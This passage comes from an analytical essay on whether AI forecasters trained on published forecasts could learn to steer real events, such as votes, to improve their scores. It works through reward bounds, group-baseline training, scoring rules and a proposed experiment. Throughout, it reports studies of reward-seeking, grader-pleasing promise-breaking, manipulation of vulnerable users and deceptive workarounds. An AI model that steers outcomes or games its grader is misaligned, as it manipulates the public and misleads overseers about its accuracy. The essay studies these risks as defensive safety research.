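The average gain over a dataset is at most the share of influenceable questions times the largest gain on any one of them, plus any gain on the remaining questions. In the running example of 10,000 questions, 10% are influenceable. If those questions were all coin flips and a forecaster could fully control them, the average gain would be 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. That equals the entire improvement from training in the 2025 run by Turtel and colleagues, where the best version lowered the score from 0.215 to 0.190.

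That kind of control is unlikely. If each influenceable question has an honest probability of 70% and an influence size of five percentage points, the average gain is at most 0.00225, about an eleventh of the training improvement. With a steady response, the gain is about 0.00001.

The questions labelled "no" may also add to the average, because the label means only that the influence size is one point or less. For any influence size $\delta$ up to one half, the largest possible gain is $\delta(1-\delta)$, which occurs when the honest probability is $\delta$ and steering brings it to zero. At one point this is 0.0099, so the 9,000 questions labelled "no" could add up to 0.0089 to the average. Most of them probably have an influence size of practically zero, because they are about weather or about outcomes that no reader would change. If an auditor confirmed this for 8,000 of them, the possible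 addition would fall to about 0.001.

The ten-point threshold is useful here too. Suppose that 2% of the questions exceed ten points and another 8% lie between one and ten. The limit is then

$$0.02 \times 0.25 + 0.08 \times 0.09 + 0.90 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.021$$

compared with 0.034 if the auditor knows only that 10% exceed one point. Better still, an auditor with labellers' estimates of $\delta$ and the market price on the forecast date, as a stand-in for $q$, can work out a limit for each question and average them.

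### Which questions count most in training

The average should give each question the weight it has in training. If question $i$ supplies a fraction $w_i$ of the rewards and allows a gain of at most $g_i$, the average gain over the run is at most $\sum_i w_i g_i$. The effective share is the total weight of the influenceable questions, which can differ a lot from their share by simple count.

*FutureWorld* resamples its questions daily to even out the subjects, and within each subject it groups similar questions and keeps one from each group. Suppose politics makes up 4% of the questions before this step, and half of the political questions but no others are influenceable, so the share is 2%. If the resampling spreads the questions evenly over ten subjects, politics rises to 10% and the share to about 5%. An auditor who sampled the questions before resampling would report less than half the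 share that remains afterward.

Repeated forecasts also change how much weight each event gets in training. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events but 3,965 forecasting tasks, because their model forecast each event on several dates. If political events stay open longer and are forecast on more dates, they get more weight. The size of the influence may also differ between dates, since a forecast made three months before a vote leaves people more time to react than one made the day before.

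### What the limit assumes

$\delta$ is zero for resolved-question training and close to zero for live training with private forecasts, so the limit is too. The figures above would therefore apply if the developer published forecasts on the same questions before the event and trained on the results.

The limit is relative to an honest forecaster with the same information, so it leaves out any improvement from learning to forecast better. It also assumes that an honest forecast exists, which isn't true in the pandemic example from Boeken and colleagues. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can still be calibrated in such cases, however the outcome responds to the forecast, if it chooses at random among several forecasts.

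Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have the worst possible squared error, in a case where steering the outcome would give a much lower error. He treats this as a reason to want more from forecasts than calibration, but a safety auditor would see it as a reason to worry about training on squared error.

The limit also assumes that each forecast affects only its own question. Forecasts about a swing state could also affect the presidency, and a forecaster might accept a worse score on one question to improve its scores on twenty others. In that case the auditor should define $\delta$ as the largest change that all the published forecasts together could cause. If the model has other means of influence, such as posting online or placing bets, $\delta$ has to include their effects too. The maximum of 0.25 per yes/no question holds regardless, because no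 forecaster can do better than a perfect score.

### Why the best forecast is usually not honest

A forecast can be badly misleading even when the reward for steering is small. In the ballot example, a gain of 0.0027 came with an error of more than five points.

Oesterheld and colleagues study this gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one honest forecast exists and another forecast earns a better expected score. If the response is a smooth curve drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

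Their bounds on the error depend on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast. Let $L$ be the largest change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, the result becomes

$$|p - q(p)| \le L\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$$

where $p$ is the best forecast and $q(p)$ the probability that follows from publishing it. In the ballot example $L$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 76.7%, so the bound is 5.3 points, which is exactly the error.

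The steepness $L$ can be large even when the influence size $\delta$ is small. If a forecast can move the probability by five points in total, and the whole change happens between forecasts of 74% and 75%, then $L$ is at least 5 and the bound on the error is useless. The limit on the gain is still 0.0225 at an honest forecast of 70%. An auditor who measures $\delta$ can therefore calculate a limit on the reward for steering, but needs to know how the probability responds to the forecast to say how inaccurate the forecasts might become.

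In their simulations of yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues assumed that the probability of the outcome changes linearly with the forecast. For slopes up to one half, some questions reached the bound exactly. For steeper slopes, the errors shrank, partly because a forecast can't go above 100%.

They also drew 1,000 random response rules for questions with five possible outcomes, and kept the 948 that their software could solve within two minutes. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the distance for a forecast seven points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. But these rules gave the forecaster a great deal of influence, with an average steepness of about 0.56 by the paper's figures. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions where a forecast moves the outcome by a point or two.

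### Scoring rules that would keep the forecaster honest

For yes/no questions, a developer who knows $L$ can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best forecast as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one from an exponential function. In a simplified form, the reward is

$$S(p,y) = \frac{e^{Kp}}{K} + e^{Kp}(y-p)$$

and the best forecast misses the resulting probability by at most $L/K$. With $L = 0.2$, keeping the error within one point requires $K = 20$.

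But the penalty for a small error then grows in proportion to $e^{20p}$, so it is about 22,000 times as large near 75% as near 25%. A model trained this way would have hardly any incentive to get the low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

The rule also leaves room for steering when several forecasts would be honest. This version gives a higher reward for higher probabilities, so in the bank example it would favour 90% over 10%. A developer could reverse the rule to favour 10%, but would then be deciding which way the forecaster should push the outcome.

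With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When $L$ is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to $L$. One way to see why is that a yes/no forecast is a point on a line, where a score can get steeper and steeper in one direction. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, so it can also move sideways, to other forecasts with the same honest score. A rule that penalised sideways errors heavily enough everywhere would need all its curves of equal honest score to bend so sharply that they closed into tiny loops. The loops can't all be tiny across the whole triangle, because a loop that surrounds another must be larger.

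The forecaster can use those sideways moves if they shift the outcome in a way that raises its reward. In a three-candidate race, for instance, overstating one minor candidate's chance at the expense of the other's might split the opposition and make the favourite more likely to win. The question of who becomes Ukraine's next prime minister is of this type, as are many of the open-ended questions written from news articles.

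### Rewards other than the Brier score

The maximum of 0.25 applies to the yes/no Brier score. Turtel and colleagues used the log score as the reward in *Future-as-Label*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under the log score, an honest forecaster's expected loss on a coin flip is 0.693, which is the most that steering could gain over honesty. If 10% of the questions are influenceable, the gain from steering them is at most 0.069 averaged over all questions, though log and Brier points aren't directly comparable.

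Compared with the Brier score, the log score gives a relatively larger reward for making a near-certain event certain. Under the log score, moving a coin flip from 50% to 55% gains at most 0.005, while moving an event from 95% to 100% gains 0.199, about 40 times as much. Under the Brier score, the second gain is 19 times the first.

A forecaster also has more to gain from steering if it has already committed to a forecast. If it has published 99%, each percentage point by which it then raises the event's probability improves its expected score by 0.046 under the log score and 0.0098 under the Brier score. This difference would matter for an agent that can act on the world after forecasting. Mantic, however, chose the Brier score because it made training more stable than the log score did, according to Thinking Machines, perhaps because its values are bounded.

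Adding a point for a correct answer, as Chandak and colleagues do, changes the incentive more. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model reports $q$, its expected reward is $q + q^2$. Any increase in $q$ then raises the expected reward, even from 50%, where a five-point nudge gains 0.10 instead of 0.0025. Their reward has a range three times as wide, but after adjusting for that, the nudge still gains about 14 times as much. They trained on resolved questions, so their model could not raise its reward by steering.

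Questions with several possible outcomes also need a different maximum. Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors over all outcomes. With four equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.75, so steering could improve the score by up to 0.75.

### Eight rollouts and one outcome

The calculation so far assumes that training uses the reward directly, but group-based training first subtracts the group's average. When one rollout's forecast steers the outcome, the other rollouts in the group share that outcome and benefit too, so the subtraction removes most of the gain. It weakens influence through search queries in much the same way.

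Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in a group forecast 70% and the eighth forecasts 78%. The event has a 70% chance of happening, but if the developer publishes the 78% forecast, the chance rises to 75%. The table shows the expected rewards.

| | The 78% forecast | Each 70% forecast | Group average | Credit to the 78% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance stays at 70% | −0.2164 | −0.2100 | −0.2108 | −0.0056 |
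| Chance rises to 75% | −0.1884 | −0.1900 | −0.1898 | +0.0014 |
| Effect of influence | +0.0280 | +0.0200 | +0.0210 | +0.0070 |

Influence increases the steering rollout's reward by 0.028, but subtracting the group's average reward removes three quarters of that gain. In general, if influence raises the event's probability by $d$, a rollout with forecast $p_i$ in a group with average forecast $\bar p$ receives extra credit of $2d(p_i - \bar p)$.

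The remaining 0.007 is enough to turn a negative credit into a positive one. Training would slightly encourage the 78% forecast, whereas without influence it would discourage that forecast as inaccurate. But if the developer publishes only one of the eight forecasts, chosen at random, the 78% forecast affects the outcome only one time in eight. Its average credit is then about −0.005, so training discourages it.

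Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general version of this result. When the rewards in a group of $K$ rollouts depend on each other, subtracting the group average gives a rollout's effect on the others' rewards a weight of $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1/7 for eight rollouts. In the example, the steering rollout raises the other seven rewards by 0.14 in total, so it loses 0.02 of its own 0.028. Multiplying the remaining 0.008 by 7/8, because the group average includes the rollout's own reward, gives 0.007.

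Gao and colleagues studied rewards for varied answers, where the cancellation is a problem. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human opinions, using two answers per question, and the group average made it collapse onto the majority answer. Their proposed fix, Team-GRPO, rewards each response for its effect on the whole group. If a developer used it for live forecasting with published forecasts, it would reward steering in full, including the benefit to the other rollouts.

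The cancellation also depends on the baseline. A learned baseline, as in the ReMax version of the 2025 run, doesn't change with the other rollouts' rewards, so the steering rollout would keep credit for the whole 0.028.

The rollouts must also share an outcome. If thousands of people each ask whether they will go to the gym today, the developer could show each person a different rollout. Each rollout would then have its own outcome, and subtracting the average would cancel very little.

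### Dividing by the spread

Standard GRPO divides the credit by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes small differences count as much as large ones. In the group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.014 if the event happens and 0.039 if it doesn't. After the division, the 78% forecast receives a credit of +2.65 or −2.65, whatever the size of the original difference. Influence adds 0.26 to the forecast's expected credit with the division, compared with 0.007 without it.

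Division raises credits on every question, but by different amounts. In the group from the first section, with forecasts from 20% to 70%, it multiplies credits by five or six. In this group it multiplies them by 73 if the event happens and by 26 if it doesn't. Questions on which the rollouts nearly agree therefore gain weight in training relative to the others. If influenceable questions tend to produce such agreement, a 10% share of them could have much more than 10% of the effect.

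The division pushed forecasts in the 2025 run towards 0% and 100%, and it does the same in simpler settings. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained a very simple model on 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of "yes" answers. With the division, the model learned to forecast 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. Without the division, its forecasts differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

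The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between forecast and frequency was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it.

Extreme forecasts also move outcomes furthest when the response is steady. In the ballot example, publishing 99% raises the measure's chance of passing from 70% to almost 76%. A forecaster trained with the division could influence votes as a side effect of overconfidence, even if its training questions had all resolved, so that it got no reward for steering. Switching between the Brier and log scores doesn't solve this, since Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts too extreme under both.

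## Whether a small share keeps a model from learning to steer

The limit on the reward is the most a model could earn by steering. But a model can pick up habits that earn very little, or sometimes nothing, during training. So a developer who finds that 10% of a dataset is influenceable still has to ask whether the other 90% would keep the model from learning to steer.

### Noise hides the average gain

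Luck makes forecasting rewards very noisy. An honest forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so rewards on such questions have a standard deviation of nearly 0.2. In the running example, 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are influenceable. If steering gains the full 0.0225 on each of those, the average reward over the dataset rises by 0.00225. Chance alone shifts that average by about 0.002, so the gain would be hard to tell from luck. This is the best argument that a small share protects a developer.

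A small share doesn't keep a model from learning to steer if the model can tell which questions are influenceable. On those 1,000 questions alone, the gain is 0.0225, while chance shifts their average by only about 0.006. Training doesn't calculate these averages, but it has a similar effect, because an update on a question about a ballot measure mostly changes the model's forecasts on questions with similar wording. The model needn't understand why higher forecasts score better on influenceable questions. Recognising these questions shouldn't be hard, since a language model that can label them for an auditor can also notice them while forecasting.

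If this is right, the number of influenceable questions matters more than their share. Adding 90,000 weather questions would cut the share from 10% to 1%, but the model would still be trained on the same 1,000 influenceable questions and get the same rewards on them.

Noise does protect the developer when influence is weak. If the chance of the event rises steadily by a total of five percentage points as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%, steering gains about 0.00011 on a question where the honest forecast is 70%. The model would need about 2.7 million such questions before the gain was as large as the effect of chance.

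### A model that targeted 2% of users

The closest experiment on dilution is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot, using the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by a language model. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user's background hinted at which kind they were, for example by suggesting that they were easily convinced or made their own decisions.

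When only 2% of users were vulnerable and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller fractions. It also held when the researchers stopped describing the vulnerable users as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

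Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall by much. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing clean examples into bad training data can strengthen the bad data's effect.

The comparison with forecasting is loose. A vulnerable user rewarded the harmful answer directly, whereas a ballot measure still fails a quarter of the time after a forecaster raises its chances from 70% to 75%. Each user also judged a separate conversation, so no step like subtracting a group average cancelled the gain. But the chatbot first had to produce, by chance, answers that its safety training discouraged. A forecaster only has to give a slightly different number, and its rollouts on one question already vary by several percentage points.

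This is an early result on a model with eight billion parameters, but harmful behaviour also emerged when the researchers repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Models that learn to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of what larger models learn about the process that scores them. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only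 by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preference. On coding tasks, later versions also followed the grader over users and developers more often, while their choices between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

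The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

None of these experiments tested forecasters, but they bear on what a developer can conclude from a low share. On a question about tomorrow's temperature, a model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to get a high score give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when a forecast can change the outcome. Training on questions with settled outcomes therefore can't favour the model that tries to be accurate. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that broader training can't penalise a model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward.

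Broader training may even make score-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough.

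Even so, adding weather and sports questions wouldn't necessarily teach a forecaster to chase its score. On a weather question, thinking about the score gives no advantage over thinking about the weather. A forecaster is more likely to have picked up the habit in earlier training on tasks such as coding, where models can exploit graders' mistakes. The share of influenceable questions in the forecasting data doesn't show whether it did.

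A trait can also spread without being what the reward targets. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability, and $\Delta T$ is the change in the trait's average level. A trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to earn more reward. The researchers trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer beside each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

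A forecaster could become overconfident in the same way. If its sports favourites usually win, it may learn to round 93% up to 99% and then do the same on elections, where extreme forecasts can sway votes as a side effect.

### Hudson's four routes

A model could also learn to steer although no update ever rewarded it for changing an outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which this could happen:

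1. The model searches. It considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, including any effect on the event.
2. Something other than the training updates selects for steering. A developer might train several copies and replace the worst with copies of the best, or customers might move to whichever company has the best record.
3. The model generalises. It trains only on past events, and a developer then deploys it where it knows that its forecasts can affect outcomes.
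4. Developers build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based updates, the small adjustments to a model's weights that training now relies on.

A low share helps protect against the second route, because a developer or customer who compares versions by their overall record sees only the average. On 1,000 published questions, 10% of them influenceable, steering at the full limit would improve the average by 0.00225, while chance would shift it by about 0.006. The protection weakens as the record grows, and it would also be weaker for a customer who buys only election forecasts, since a much higher share of those questions would be influenceable.

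A small share of influenceable questions gives hardly any protection against search, in which a model finds a way to steer by reasoning about it. AI forecasters already write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked whether a measure will pass, a model might reason that a forecast of 75% would make the newspapers and that the publicity would help the measure pass. It needs only one influenceable question to act on that idea.

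The generalisation route matters most for today's forecasters because nearly all of them train on resolved questions. Hudson doubts that training a model only on questions its forecasts can't affect would give it the right incentives on questions they can affect.

An economic model in Gao and Wolitzky's *Training for Alignment* (2026) gives some support to this doubt. A trainer chooses some situations and prescribes what an agent must do in them. The agent adjusts its own bias in response, follows its training in those situations, and acts on the new bias everywhere else. Training therefore affects untrained situations only through the bias. If the bias can take any form, including zero in trained situations and large elsewhere, training no longer improves behavior in untrained situations. For a forecaster, the trained situations are settled questions and the untrained ones are live questions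 with an audience.

Hudson's own experiment is more encouraging. He trained small neural networks in an artificial world where their predictions affected a decision-maker's choice, and they learned to push the choice towards outcomes that were easier to predict. When he continued the training without rewarding that influence, which he compares to training on historical data, the manipulation decreased. But these networks had no way to tell whether a prediction would affect anything, whereas a language model often can, from the date or from an instruction that its forecast will go on a website.

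### Dropping the influenceable questions

The simplest response is to remove every question the classifier flags as influenceable. In the running example, this would discard more than 500 harmless questions and miss 15% of the 1,000 influenceable ones. That would leave about 150 influenceable questions among the remaining 8,600, or 1.7%, which is close to the share of users who were vulnerable and whom the chatbot learned to target.

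Filtering by topic would remove more of the influenceable questions, but also more useful training data. Politics, for example, makes up 40% of Afifi and colleagues' training set, and political questions are the ones governments and companies most want forecast. A forecaster trained without them would still be asked about elections, and nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy it would lose.

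Filtering can also lead a model to learn subtler behaviour. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to veto harmful conversations before they reached training. In a setting where a booking tool always failed, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying that it had made the booking. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to catch. A filter on questions differs from one on answers, but in live training the model would still be rewarded for steering on the questions that the labellers missed.

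A narrow filter that removes only questions above the ten-point threshold makes more sense. It would remove the questions with the most reward for steering and keep most questions about politics. Questions about which words someone will say probably have large influence sizes, and they have little value to anyone who isn't betting on them. Mantic already drops such questions as low-quality.

### Resolved questions and withheld forecasts

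Training only on resolved questions removes the direct reward for steering, and the developer can still include subjects such as elections and central-bank decisions. However, answers can leak into the training material, and the questions are always somewhat out of date. The model could also still learn to steer through generalisation.

Live training with forecasts withheld until resolution gives fresher questions and nearly the same protection, as long as nobody outside the project sees anything the model sends out. A developer who also sells forecasts can't withhold all of them. One solution is to publish forecasts only on questions that stay out of training, and never use the results of those forecasts to decide which version of the model to keep. This rule is hard to follow for a company that relies mainly on its public record to attract customers.

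For most developers, these two arrangements are better than dropping questions, and choosing between them matters less than keeping published results out of training. Neither shows what the model would do if it knew people were reading, so a developer who plans to publish should test for that separately.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A developer who does want to train on published forecasts can change the scoring. Hudson proposes joint scoring, in which each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. For two forecasters A and B and the Brier reward, A receives

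$$S_A = -(p_A-y)^2+(p_B-y)^2$$

If the event has probability $q$, the expected value is

$$E[S_A] = (p_B-q)^2-(p_A-q)^2$$

The $q(1-q)$ term, which gave a single forecaster an incentive to steer, cancels. Making the event more predictable helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage.

If the developer publishes A's forecast on the ballot measure and B sees it before answering, B can forecast the resulting probability exactly. If A publishes its honest forecast of 70%, both score the same. If A publishes 77%, the measure's chance of passing rises only to about 71%, B forecasts that, and A scores 0.003 worse than B. Under the ordinary Brier score, A would have gained about 0.003 by publishing 77% instead of 70%.

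Training that subtracts a group average already applies most of Hudson's rule. In a group of eight, a rollout's reward minus the group average equals seven eighths of the difference between its reward and the average of the other seven, which is the same as the rule apart from a constant factor. The remaining problem is that the other rollouts don't see the published forecast. In the earlier example, the published 78% forecast raised the chance to 75% and earned credit because it was then more accurate than the seven forecasts of 70%. If the other seven rollouts had seen the 78% first, they could have answered 75%, and the eighth would have lost credit.

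With this fix, the other rollouts might copy the published number, which would give every rollout the same score and leave no score differences to train on. Joint scoring also leaves A indifferent between two honest forecasts, so it removes the reward for choosing the more predictable future without identifying the better one.

The method also requires the forecasters to have the same information, an assumption Hudson's proofs rely on. If B knows nothing and always answers 50%, its reward is −0.25 whatever happens, and A again has its full incentive to steer. Rollouts that read the same headlines probably have similar enough information, but agents that run their own searches may not.

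Hudson's main result concerns a different arrangement, in which forecasters give one probability for each action a decision-maker could take. These conditional forecasts prevent the ordinary kind of influence but allow another. In an example he takes from earlier work, an event has a 50% chance under one action and 25% under another, and the decision-maker wants it to happen. An honest forecaster gets the first action chosen and has an expected log score of −0.693. If it claims that the first action gives only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second action and the expected score improves to −0.562. The false forecast is never checked because the decision-maker didn't take the first action. Hudson proves that joint scoring removes this incentive when at least two forecasters share the same information and the decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action.

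Boeken and colleagues instead suggest scoring a forecast by an estimate of its distance from the probability that it brings about. For a yes/no question, that distance can be $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $q$ is the probability it brings about. A single outcome isn't enough to estimate this without bias, but two independent outcomes under the same forecast, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are enough because the average of $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$ is $(p-q)^2$. Thousands of people asking whether they will go to the gym could supply such outcomes, but an election can't, because it happens only once.

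### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have trained a forecaster in an environment where its forecasts can affect outcomes while varying the share of influenceable questions. A simulator could do this by giving each question a hidden probability and a hidden rule for how readers respond to the forecast. On a weather question, the forecast would have no effect. On a ballot measure, a forecast of 75% or more might reach the newspapers and raise the chance of passing from 70% to 75%. The model would see only the question's wording and some headlines, as it does now. The simulator would publish the forecast from one of the model's rollouts, then draw the outcome.

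The training sets should separate the number of influenceable questions from their share:

| Influenceable questions | All questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

If diluting influenceable questions keeps a model from learning to steer, steering should weaken as their share falls from 100% to 1% with their number fixed at 1,000. If the model treats influenceable questions separately, the models from the three runs with 1,000 of them should steer about equally, and the model from the run with 100 should steer less.

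Measuring steering would be easy, because the simulator can compute the probability that follows from every forecast. On new questions, the researchers would record how far each forecast lies from that probability, and how often the model picks the higher-scoring of two honest forecasts. Each run needs a control model that trains on the same questions while the simulated readers respond to someone else's forecasts. The control can learn that publishing forecasts changes votes, but it is never rewarded for changing them itself. Any difference between the two models is then due to the reward for influence.

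A sensible first test would use conditions that favour steering, such as an influence size of 20 points and a learned baseline in place of the group average. If no model steers even at a share of 100%, the smaller shares don't need testing. If some do, the researchers can reduce the influence size to five points, restore the group average, and see which change stops the steering.

The same simulator could test Hudson's doubt about generalisation. Researchers would train a model only on resolved questions, then ask it about new ballot measures twice, once with a note that nobody will see the forecast and once with a note that every newspaper will print it. An honest forecaster may also change its answer, since publication can change the probability, so the test would use only cases where the same forecast is honest under both notes. If the model still moves to a higher-scoring forecast when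 it expects readers, training on resolved questions has not kept it from steering.
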